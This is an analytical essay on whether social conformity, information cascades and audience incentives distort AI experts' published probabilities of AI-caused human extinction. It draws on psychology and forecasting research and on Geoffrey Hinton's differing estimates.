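Other experiments with payment have given conflicting results, and one is relevant to AI. Baron and colleagues had 90 people identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. When the task was easy, offering money for accuracy cut errors by about half, to 15%. When it was hard, the money increased conformity. People who badly want to be right but cannot tell the answer have good reason to consult others, even if the others are wrong. Baron's sample was small, but Bhanot and Williamson found something similar with 391 people online, who chose the most popular answer to trivia questions more often when paid for correct answers.

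Franzen and Mader also asked participants five political questions, with the confederates all answering yes or all answering no. 72% of participants supported more power for trade unions when the confederates favored it, and 29% did when the confederates opposed it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader treat this as close to the error rate for judging lines, but the two figures measure different things, because the 38 points compare two groups pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points. Participants also answered aloud, so the gap does not show whether anyone's opinion changed.

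### From lines to extinction

All these participants were lay people, most of them students, but other reasons for caution in applying the results to AI experts are stronger. Some suggest that the effects might be larger among experts, and others that they might be smaller.

Participants in Asch's experiment could see the right answer, so following the group was a mistake that researchers could count. Nobody can yet see whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, so if an expert moves from 30% to 20% after hearing her colleagues, researchers can't tell whether she has made a mistake. This makes the question much closer to Sherif's light. The experiments with payment also suggest that people rely on others more when a question is hard and the answer matters. Informational influence on AI experts could therefore be stronger than the line studies imply.

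Normative influence could be weaker or stronger among AI experts than in Asch's experiments. Asch's groups were unanimous, whereas AI experts publicly disagree by several orders of magnitude, so almost anyone can find an ally. But a single team or friendship group may be close to unanimous. Asch's participants were also among strangers they need never meet again, while an AI researcher's colleagues may review her papers and recommend her for jobs. Franzen and Mader wonder whether pressure is greater among people who know each other, or whether friends find dissent easier to accept. An AI researcher may also be harder to sway because she has probably thought about AI for longer than the Bern students in Franzen and Mader's study had thought about political questions such as the powers of the employers' association.

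Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates informational from normative influence on AI experts' probabilities of extinction. It would need four randomly assigned groups. Half the experts would see their colleagues' estimates before answering, and half would not. Within each half, some would answer anonymously and others would give their answers to those colleagues under their own names. Among the anonymous experts, the effect of seeing the estimates would combine informational influence and anchoring. Any additional effect among the named experts would be normative influence. A fifth group could be shown the same numbers, truthfully described as random, to estimate the effect of anchoring alone.

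### Hinton's two numbers

Without such an experiment, the best-known evidence about an AI expert is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton. In June 2024, in a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, which tests what AI models can do, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

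On a favourable reading, this is sound deference. More than 50% was his independent impression and 10 to 20% his all-things-considered view, and he gave the public the second because he thought it more likely to be right. The arithmetic allows this, but only if he deferred heavily. Suppose he took a weighted average:

all-things-considered view = w × own impression + (1 − w) × average of others

If his own impression was 50%, then its weight, w, was at most 0.4, even if everyone else he knew said zero. If the others averaged 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, w was between 0.11 and 0.33. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, as some forecasters do, puts w between 0.25 and 0.53. These figures are upper limits, because he said "more than 50%", and only illustrations, because nobody else knows whose opinions he had in mind. Still, someone who sees himself as one of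 several well-informed people could reasonably use weights like these.

The other reading is that he suppressed a dissenting signal, still believing the higher number but giving the lower one because it was easier to defend in company. He said that he *thinks* the risk is more than 50% but doesn't *say* so, and he did not say that other people had persuaded him it was lower. However, he disclosed the higher number himself, on a recording, which counts against deliberate concealment, though his listeners worked on AI safety and were unlikely to find 50% outlandish.

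The remark alone can't settle which reading is right, and both may be partly true, but other evidence would help. If Hinton wrote an anonymous estimate, or had to choose between bets at different odds, an answer of 15% would favour deference and an answer above 50% would favour suppression. If he is deferring to well-informed peers, his estimate should rise when theirs do and depend on what they know, whereas if he is avoiding disapproval, it should change with who is listening. It would also help to know whose opinions he counted and why he trusted them.

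Hinton has not repeated the higher number since then. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he again gave 10 to 20%, though he called all such estimates wild guesses. In September he said 10% on the BBC, in reply to an interviewer who had asked about "greater than 10%", and added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning*, 2026).

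In October Hinton replied to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had called the 10 to 20% figure "not grounded on science". Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In November he told Kennedy (2026) that there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity, but gave no number (*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

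In the BBC interview, Hinton said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. This is hard to fit with either reading, because his expected date had moved decades closer while the probability range he gave in August was the same as in 2024. Deference could explain the unchanged range if the people he defers to had not changed their minds, but so could the habit of repeating a familiar answer. Or he may mean what he says about wild guesses and have no precise belief, in which case "more than 50%" and "10 to 20%" are both rough ways of saying that the risk is serious.

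### What people in AI safety report

Other people in and around AI safety have described social pressure on their estimates, mostly in online discussions between about 2021 and 2023. Their accounts are testimony from people who chose to come forward, so nobody can say how typical they are.

Some described pressure to give high numbers. One sceptic of high estimates observed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works, often raised their estimates of the risk, and took this as a sign of social influence. The sceptic also felt pressure to treat a prominent researcher's objection to multiplying the probabilities of successive steps as a refutation, but thought it deserved only some weight. Another participant alleged that the organisers of certain workshops on clear thinking had also been secretly trying to make people afraid of AI. Someone who had attended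 two of these workshops thought one was excellent and the other decent, and found neither dishonest.

The Bay Area observation has other explanations. People who move there hear more arguments, which is ordinary informational influence, and people who are already becoming worried have more reason to move there. One researcher with a very high estimate of the risk accepted that some social pressure existed, but thought that people outside the field faced stronger pressure in the opposite direction. This researcher had found it hard to take the idea of AI overthrowing humanity seriously because it sounded like science fiction, and had needed the company of other people to think about it properly.

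Others described pressure against sounding alarmist. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and one reader suspected a wider habit of understatement. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published a range of 1% to 10% for a severe catastrophe within a century. That same year, the reader had estimated from private correspondence that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk above 10%. Another reader doubted this estimate and offered to bet against it. The two 2017 figures also covered different events and time spans, so the gap between them is weak evidence of understatement. Carlsmith replied that he had tried not to err in either direction, and that his probability could reasonably range from 0.1% to 40%.

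Jacob Coxon has more recently given testimony of the same kind, claiming that senior people at AI companies sound measured in the press and frightened in private. These accounts are compatible. A researcher may feel pressure to state a high probability at a party in Berkeley and a low one to a newspaper, so pressures from different groups need not cancel out.

### The argument that conformity distorts the estimates

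People who distrust published probabilities of AI catastrophe often have something like this argument in mind:

1. Experts know each other's numbers.
2. They move their own numbers towards them.
3. They move further than the evidence warrants.
4. Listeners take the resulting numbers as independent.

If all four are true, a set of expert estimates looks like better evidence than it is. Each needs separate support.

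Experts can easily find each other's numbers. Scribner's article, for instance, lists Hinton's range alongside the 99.99% of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But an expert who knows these figures still has to choose which to follow, and trying to follow them all would pull the expert's estimate both up and down. The argument that experts follow others' numbers is stronger for the numbers of their own colleagues and friends, which outsiders usually can't see. It is also weak for the many machine-learning researchers who rarely discuss extinction with anyone.

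There is less evidence that experts change their estimates in response to other people's views, though Hinton said that he did. An 80,000 Hours staff member, writing in a personal capacity, described "deferring at a discount" to people who knew a great deal about AI and thought the risk was high, and ending up near 5%. The discount was partly to allow for social pressure on those people. Similar estimates within a group are not enough to show that its members influenced one another. People who already think the risk is high are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a safety team could agree closely without any such influence. Experts may also change their estimates together because they have all read about the same new model. If conformity across the whole field were very strong, published estimates would be unlikely to still range from practically zero to above 99%.

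The claim that experts move too far is the hardest to defend, because philosophers have argued seriously for moving a long way. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen argues that each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. If Lena's colleagues are her peers in this sense, she ought to move from 30% to 20%, and an expert who never moves is biased.

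Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that giving peers equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. If one researcher has assessed the arguments correctly and the other has not, the first loses accuracy by meeting the second halfway. That is true, but it is little help to a researcher who can't tell which of the two she is. Adam Elga favours equal weight, but his *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues that on tangled questions people disagree about so many connected matters that they don't regard each other as peers. This limit matters more than Kelly's objection for AI risk, which seems to be such a question. A researcher who thinks that superintelligence is near and alignment is hard will often think that her opponents are wrong about how current models work, which past predictions failed and who counts as an expert. She and her opponents then both have some excuse for not splitting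 the difference.

A large move towards colleagues' estimates is not in itself a distortion, but it becomes one if the expert drops it in private, or treats ten colleagues as ten independent sources when they all relied on the same two papers. Nobody has measured how often either happens among AI experts.

Whether listeners take the numbers as independent is also untested, though the way people publish them encourages it. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book on the danger of AI, gives Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and correctly describes it as his personal estimate. Constantin's news report gives 10% to 20%. A reader of either would not learn from the number that Hinton had another one, or that the two differ because only the lower one takes other people's opinions into account. Knowing that experts talk to each other is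 not enough to correct for this, even if the mistake is the listener's and not a distortion of the expert's estimate. Someone who averages Hinton's 10% to 20% with the estimates of the people he consulted counts their opinions twice and mostly leaves out his own.

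## Why many similar estimates may carry little information

When experts have already taken one another's opinions into account, as Hinton had, averaging dozens of their estimates can provide little more information than averaging a handful.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging helps because people make different mistakes. If one person guesses 80 sweets too many for a jar and another guesses 60 too few, their average is only 10 too high. With many independent guessers and no common bias, the average gets very close to the truth. But if everyone overlooks the jar's raised base and this adds 50 sweets to each guess, it also adds 50 to the average, and asking more people won't remove that error.

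Human extinction will either happen or not, so it is less obvious what counts as an error in an expert's probability. A workable definition is the difference between that probability and the one a careful reasoner would give after seeing all the experts' evidence. Nobody can measure this difference, but the arithmetic of averaging still applies to it.

Suppose n experts each have an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if there is no overall bias), and the errors of any two experts have an average correlation of r. If r is 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of their average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances between pairs of experts:

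variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 experts and r = 0.3 this is 40 / 12.7, or about 3.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
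| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between experts' errors, so at r = 0.3 adding 960 experts to a panel of 40 provides almost no information. Finding 40 experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would help far more. Robin Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978 that the more people's estimates are correlated, the less a group average improves on one person's estimate, according to *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018).

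The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. It would mean that 30% of the variance in the experts' errors came from something they all shared, such as the same few papers or the same mistaken picture of how AI will develop.

No one can estimate r from a single set of answers, because a shared error moves every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and r is 0.3. The 40 answers will typically have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide 8.4 by √40 and conclude that the average was accurate to about 1.3 points. The correct figure is about 5.6 points, more than four times as large.

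### Counting the first speaker repeatedly

Experts can also come to share an error by listening to each other. Suppose four of them speak in turn on a panel. The first thinks the risk is 40% and says so. The other three privately think it is 10%, but each wants to take the earlier speakers seriously and so averages her own estimate with all the numbers already stated.

Suppose the first of four panelists says 40%, and the other three privately estimate 10% but each state the average of their own estimate and those they have already heard. The second speaker averages 10% and 40% and says 25%. The third averages 10%, 40% and 25% and also says 25%, as does the fourth. The audience hears three experts agree on 25%, although each privately estimated 10%. The four stated probabilities average 28.75%, whereas the private ones average 17.5%. If another 96 people with private estimates of 10% joined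 the panel and followed the same rule, each would also say 25%.

These speakers mistakenly treat each 25% as new evidence, when it is already partly based on the opening 40%. They do so without fearing disapproval or anchoring on an irrelevant number. In the average of the four stated probabilities, the first speaker's private opinion gets 62.5% of the weight instead of an equal 25%.

The third speaker could have avoided this if she had known how the second arrived at 25%. She could then have worked out that the second speaker's independent impression was 10%, and averaged 40%, 10% and 10% to get 20%. When experts give an all-things-considered view without saying so, others can't make that correction.

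### How a cascade starts

Information can be lost even when everybody reasons perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee modelled this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade occurs when a person does best to copy the people before her, regardless of her own information.

In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue, which is right with a probability of, say, 70%. They can see earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, follow the first few people:

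1. Ann has only her own clue, so she adopts if it is good. Everyone can infer her clue from her choice.
2. Bob adopts if his clue is also good. If it is bad, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted. Ann's clue was certainly good and Bob's probably was, so Carol should adopt even if her own clue is bad.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have adopted either way, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he adopts too, as does everyone after him.

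A cascade of rejections starts in the same way if Ann and Bob both reject. If each clue is 70% reliable, the model implies that a long line of people will settle on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person acting alone. A majority vote among 40 private clues would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and even with clues barely better than a coin toss, ten people have a less than 0.1% chance of avoiding one. Because a cascade rests on very few clues, a small amount of public news can reverse it.

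Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory on students in the 1990s. They secretly chose one of two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, then guessed which urn it was. The other students heard each guess, and correct guesses earned money. When the early guesses agreed, later students usually followed them, even when the ball they saw was more likely to come from the other urn, and some groups settled on the wrong urn this way. There is some evidence from professionals too. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed others' incorrect choices and disregarded their own information.

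### Does an exact probability prevent a cascade?

The main objection to applying this model to P(doom) is that Ann and Bob can only adopt or reject, whereas P(doom) estimates are probabilities. Carol sees what Bob chose but not how close the decision was. If they stated exact probabilities instead, Ann would say 70% after a good clue, and Bob would then say 84% if his clue was good and 50% if it was bad. Carol could work out both clues and add her own. In the version of the model where people can see all the earlier clues, their shared information keeps growing, and they eventually settle on the right choice.

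Experts who gave exact probabilities and understood how the others had reached theirs shouldn't fall into an information cascade. But experts like round numbers, and rounding leaves fewer values to choose from, so a cascade could still form.

Suppose public estimates have settled at 20% and experts round to the nearest of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, so that anything between 15% and 35% becomes 20%. Each expert finds private evidence that either multiplies or divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.3. Her probability moves to 24.5% or 16.1%, and either way she says 20%. The next expert learns nothing from her answer, so he also starts from 20% and says 20%. After ten such experts, the combined evidence would justify 78% if it all pointed towards catastrophe and under 2% if it all pointed away, but in both cases the public would hear "20%" ten times.

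Stronger evidence does change the number an expert reports. An expert at 20% will switch to 10% if her evidence lowers the odds by about 30%, but to 50% only if it more than doubles them. If experts rounded to the nearest five points, 24.5% and 16.1% would become 25% and 15%, and the next expert would notice the difference. That rounding is still very coarse at the bottom of the scale, where an expert whose estimate rises twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, would say zero both times.

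Rounding therefore brings back part of the problem, mainly by hiding many small pieces of evidence that would matter if added together. A full cascade seems unlikely in AI because experts start from very different opinions and publish their arguments, which can spread even when their stated probabilities don't change. How much evidence rounding hides among AI experts is unknown.

### Three experiments that seem to disagree

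Experiments have produced three different answers on whether hearing other people's estimates makes a group less accurate, and none of the experiments involved AI experts.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and were paid for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing. Seeing other people's answers greatly narrowed the spread without significantly improving the group's combined estimate, and the students became more confident. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, so an outsider starting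 from the middle answers would have had to include roughly one more on each side to capture it.

Becker describes a more favourable result from an experiment he published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food from a photograph. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average answer of their connections. After two revisions, the error of the group's average had fallen by 10% and the error of its median by 12%. Control groups that revised without seeing anyone else's answers showed no such gain. In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest, and the group became more or less accurate depending on which way that person's first guess pulled the others' answers.

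The result closest to professional forecasting comes from Estimize, a website where people predict companies' earnings. About a third of the users in the study were financial professionals. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, had the site hide other users' forecasts from randomly selected people, then compared each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. People who saw the other forecasts were individually more accurate, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If neither average were more likely to be better, the blind one would do at least that well about one time in 40, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence. In a pilot with 13 stocks, users forecast blind and could then see other forecasts and revise their own. The average of their blind forecasts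 was more accurate than the average of their revised ones in ten cases and less accurate in two, with one tie.

Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the change and 64% of the time in the following year.

| Study | Individual error after seeing others' answers | Spread | Error of the group's average |
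|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues, students | Fell, according to a later reanalysis | Fell sharply | No significant change |
| Becker, lay people in even networks | Fell by 23% | Fell by 43% | Fell by 10% |
| Da and Huang, professionals and amateurs | Fell | Fell by about 11% | Rose |

### What reconciles them

An identity that holds for any set of estimates removes some of the apparent conflict:

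squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

If two people forecast 10 and 30 and the answer is 25, their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. The variance of their forecasts is 100. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 25, which is the squared error of their average forecast, 20. When people listen to one another, both the average squared error and the variance usually shrink, and the group's average forecast improves only if the average squared error shrinks by more. On Estimize the variance shrank by more, because users who copied the consensus no longer contributed what only they knew.

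Which term shrinks more depends partly on who changes their mind. In Becker's experiment, people with more accurate first guesses revised them less, even after he controlled for how close those guesses already were to their neighbours', so the average moved towards the more accurate people. On Estimize, later forecasters tended to follow the users with the most-viewed pages, who were no more accurate than anyone else. Others could see these users' forecasts while still deciding on their own, so an early mistake could persist into the final consensus, as on the imaginary panel.

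Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation, the degree to which a few people dominate a network, as the key network property. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation can reverse depending on the pattern of first guesses. Groups did better with similar influence for everyone when first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their average, but better with more concentrated influence when most guesses were low and a few were enormous. A few absurd guesses can ruin a plain average, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of the people who made them. In Lorenz's murder question, the true number was 198, and the students' first guesses had a median of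 170 but an average of 838.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest group improvement. The group improvement he had found earlier did not reappear when he later used financial forecasts, although individuals again became more accurate.

AI experts lack some of the conditions that helped Becker's groups. Some experts have far more influence on their peers than others do; a single post by Hubinger, for example, had tens of millions of views. Nobody knows whether the experts who hold firm on extinction are better informed or just more stubborn. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* reports simulations in which members differed in skill and discussion eventually beat simple averaging, because members learned who performed best and followed them. People who forecast earnings can see who performs best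 every quarter, but AI experts can't do this for extinction forecasts because nobody has a track record on human extinction.

Estimize is probably the closest match to AI risk forecasting, because its forecasts arrive one after another in public and a few people attract most of the attention. If the comparison holds, an individual AI researcher may well improve her estimate by listening to others, while the average of the field's public estimates becomes less informative. Someone who wants to know the risk would then learn more from what each researcher thought before hearing the others.

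### Agreement around 10 to 20%

Hinton, Musk, Hubinger and Amodei have given similar public figures, but for different events and time spans, so some of the agreement is only apparent. Some of it also depends on whom reporters choose to quote, since the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% for most versions of the question. People with somewhat different beliefs could also give the same figure because 10 and 20 are popular round numbers.

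Suppose, though, that 40 experts all said 15% for the same carefully defined event. A listener who privately thinks 2%, and considers herself as well informed as each of them, could use the effective number to decide how far to move. Giving equal weight to her own estimate and one expert's would take her to 8.5%. Forty independent experts would take her to 14.7%. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about three people and take her to 11.8%, assuming her own error is unrelated to theirs. So even heavily overlapping opinions give her a good reason to move, and the agreement would be evidence that the estimate is not just one person's mistake or eccentricity.

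If 40 experts all put the risk between 10% and 20%, their agreement would not show that the true risk is in that range. Their estimates could all be too low because they overlooked the same route to catastrophe, or too high because they overlooked the same reason why AI systems will be easier to control than they expect. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how a biased group that exchanges estimates clusters more tightly around its biased answer while remaining far from the truth. A government that planned only for risks within the experts' range would be assuming that close agreement means accuracy.

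An expert who knows the consensus is around 15% and still says 1% or 70% may tell a listener more than another who says 15%. She must have given her own reasoning a lot of weight, so it is worth asking about. She may still be wrong, since people also ignore a consensus out of stubbornness.

Researchers could roughly estimate r by asking the same experts a hundred questions about AI that would be settled within a year or two, then comparing their errors question by question. The result might not apply to extinction, where experts have fewer facts that could lead them to different estimates and may depend even more on the same few arguments.

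## How an audience changes the number an expert gives

An expert can ignore every colleague's estimate and still give different numbers to a journalist, an employer and an anonymous questionnaire. An audience effect is a change in an expert's stated probability due to who will hear it and what they will think of the expert. Normative influence among peers is one kind, but audience effects can also occur when the listeners have given no estimates of their own, and the expert may gain by disagreeing with them. Economists have studied these effects mostly in professional forecasters, who have careers to protect and customers to attract. They have found reasons for forecasters to move both towards and away from what their audience expects.

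### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's investments even when their own information favors a different choice. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers have information that partly reflects the same facts, while the others have only noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, and an unforeseeable event can make them wrong together.

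Suppose the first manager invests, but the second has private information suggesting it is a bad investment. If she refuses and it succeeds, she alone was wrong and looks incompetent. If she copies him and it fails, employers may conclude that the same bad luck misled two able people. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that the second manager may copy the first even if able managers don't tend to make the same mistakes. Once the first has invested, employers think the investment is probably good and expect an able second manager to have seen good signs, so she looks less able if she admits to seeing bad ones.

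*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and their reputation can survive a mistake. If that holds in AI, a Nobel laureate such as Hinton can give an unusual estimate more easily than a doctoral student can. Yet Hinton has two estimates and has usually given the lower one.

### Three rewards, three forecasts

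*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that even a forecaster with nobody to copy may shade her forecast towards what the audience already expects. It also showed that a contest for attention pushes forecasts away from those expectations.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but one forecaster's own research points to 6%. She considers the two figures equally reliable, so her honest forecast is the midpoint, 4%.

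Now suppose she wants to seem well informed, and her audience takes her forecasts at face value. At the end of the year, people will infer from her forecast what her research showed and compare that with actual growth. An honest forecast of 4% would reveal that her research pointed to 6%. She thinks growth will probably be about 4%, so she would rather they believed her research had pointed to 4%. An honest forecaster with that research would have forecast 3%, so she says 3%.

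In a contest where the closest of many forecasters wins the whole prize, the expert would say about 4.5%. She thinks 4% is the most likely value, but her rivals' forecasts are more crowded towards 2%. Going from 4% to 4.5% barely lowers her chance of being right, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with.

In the general formulas, t is the precision of her own research (one divided by the variance of its error) and v is the precision of the general expectation. In this example they are equal.

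| What she gains from | Weight on her own research | Weight when t = v | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | t / (t + v) | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Seeming well informed to a trusting audience | [t / (t + v)]² | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Winning a contest | [√(t² + 4tv) − t] / 2v | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Shading her forecast helps the expert only while listeners trust it. If they know her incentive, they stop believing precise forecasts. In the simplest outcome that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out, she can then credibly say only whether her research gave a figure above or below 2%. If her research is typically off by two percentage points, listeners would take "above" to mean about 3.1%. Her forecast is then unbiased but has lost most of its detail.

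Some public statements about AI are about this coarse. In 2023 Paul Christiano published separate percentages for several bad outcomes. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The model could explain this wording, but he may have thought words expressed his uncertainty better than a figure.

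The reputation model also implies that people should be more truthful when their audience has no strong expectation for them to adjust their answers towards. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this in a laboratory and found that participants reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain. Among audiences for AI forecasts, safety researchers at a conference probably have an expectation about extinction, while a newspaper's readers may have none.

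A larger problem with applying these models to extinction is that they assume the audience eventually sees the outcome. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to credit an expert who predicted it. If humanity survives past 2036, an expert who said 1% will look better than one who said 30%, even if the evidence better supported 30%. An expert who cares how she will look in ten years therefore has a reason to give a lower number.

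Most listeners, though, judge the speaker before the outcome is known. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss two models in which the market judges managers this way, and the models predict opposite behaviour. In one, managers stay close to what the market expects. In the other, managers know how able they are and exaggerate, because able people's opinions vary more, so an unusual opinion suggests ability.

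### Forecasters who need publicity

Economic forecasters work for employers who want both accuracy and publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a setting in which the forecasters who predict the correct number share the publicity. If publicity is all that matters, forecasters spread out their predictions until no number offers a better expected share than any other. For example, if 50 forecasters all think there is a 10% chance that growth will be exactly 1%, five of them will predict 1%. The range of predictions would look like disagreement to a reader, even though all the forecasters hold the same beliefs.

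Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 20 years of forecasts in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that honours its most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies tended to stay closest to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, tended to produce the outliers. This evidence comes from professionals, but they were not randomly assigned to employers, and people with unusual views may prefer to work for themselves.

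*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) compares forecasts made for different audiences. In a quarterly survey, about 40 professional forecasters gave too little weight to information everyone had, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their own information. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, showed neither error. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that the professionals were trying to stand out, and estimate that their real disagreement was 20% to 80% smaller than the survey suggested.

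Forecasters who exaggerated their own information to stand out made their individual forecasts less accurate but improved the average. Averaging mostly cancelled the errors in their information while keeping what each of them knew. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average was 30% to 100% more precise than an average of the forecasters' true beliefs would have been. An audience that rewards unusual opinions could in principle improve the average estimate of AI risk in the same way, provided the experts had information of their own to exaggerate.

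Forecasters may revise their forecasts too far partly through ordinary misjudgement, not only because they want to stand out. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that forecasters who do not call themselves professional make the same error, though they presumably have less to gain from publicity.

A contest would reward exaggeration even more for a yes-or-no event such as extinction, because the closest forecast would be the most extreme one on the side that turned out to be correct. AI experts compete for attention, though not in a formal contest. When Zeteo collected the September 2026 posts, Hubinger's had about 80 times as many views as one by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who gave no number. The number can't explain the whole difference, since Hubinger posted earlier, and Coxon's warning had 24.1 million views without giving a probability.

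### A committee that learned it was on the record

The US Federal Reserve offers a before-and-after comparison. The committee that sets its interest rates had recorded its meetings for years, but most members didn't know until 1993 that anyone kept transcripts. The Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded what members said before and after the change. Afterwards, members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposals. Alan Greenspan was chairman throughout, but his standing rose in the 1990s, which could have discouraged dissent even without the transcripts.

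*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) partly dealt with this problem by comparing newer committee members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same chairman and economy, but the newer members had more of a reputation to build. Using software that sorts speech by topic, Hansen and colleagues found that publicity led the newer members to prepare better and cite more data, but also to engage less in back-and-forth debate. Judging by a measure of how much each member influenced later discussion, the benefit of better preparation appeared to outweigh the loss of debate.

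These studies measured what experts said while making real decisions, rather than their probabilities. They still suggest that recording an AI panel could lead speakers to read more beforehand but challenge one another less. The members reacted to an audience that would not hear them for five years, whereas an AI expert's remark can be in the news the same day.

### Answering to people whose views are known

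Psychologists have studied a similar question in experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments, most of them on lay people, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). How accountability affects people's judgement depends largely on whether they know what the audience thinks.

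People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift their answers towards that view. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, students who expected to discuss subjects such as capital punishment with a liberal gave more liberal answers, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Students who knew nothing about the other person's politics thought in more complex ways and considered more objections to their own position. People who learn about the audience only after committing to an opinion mostly look for ways to defend it.

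Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly demanding conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in the reasoning than in a particular conclusion, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

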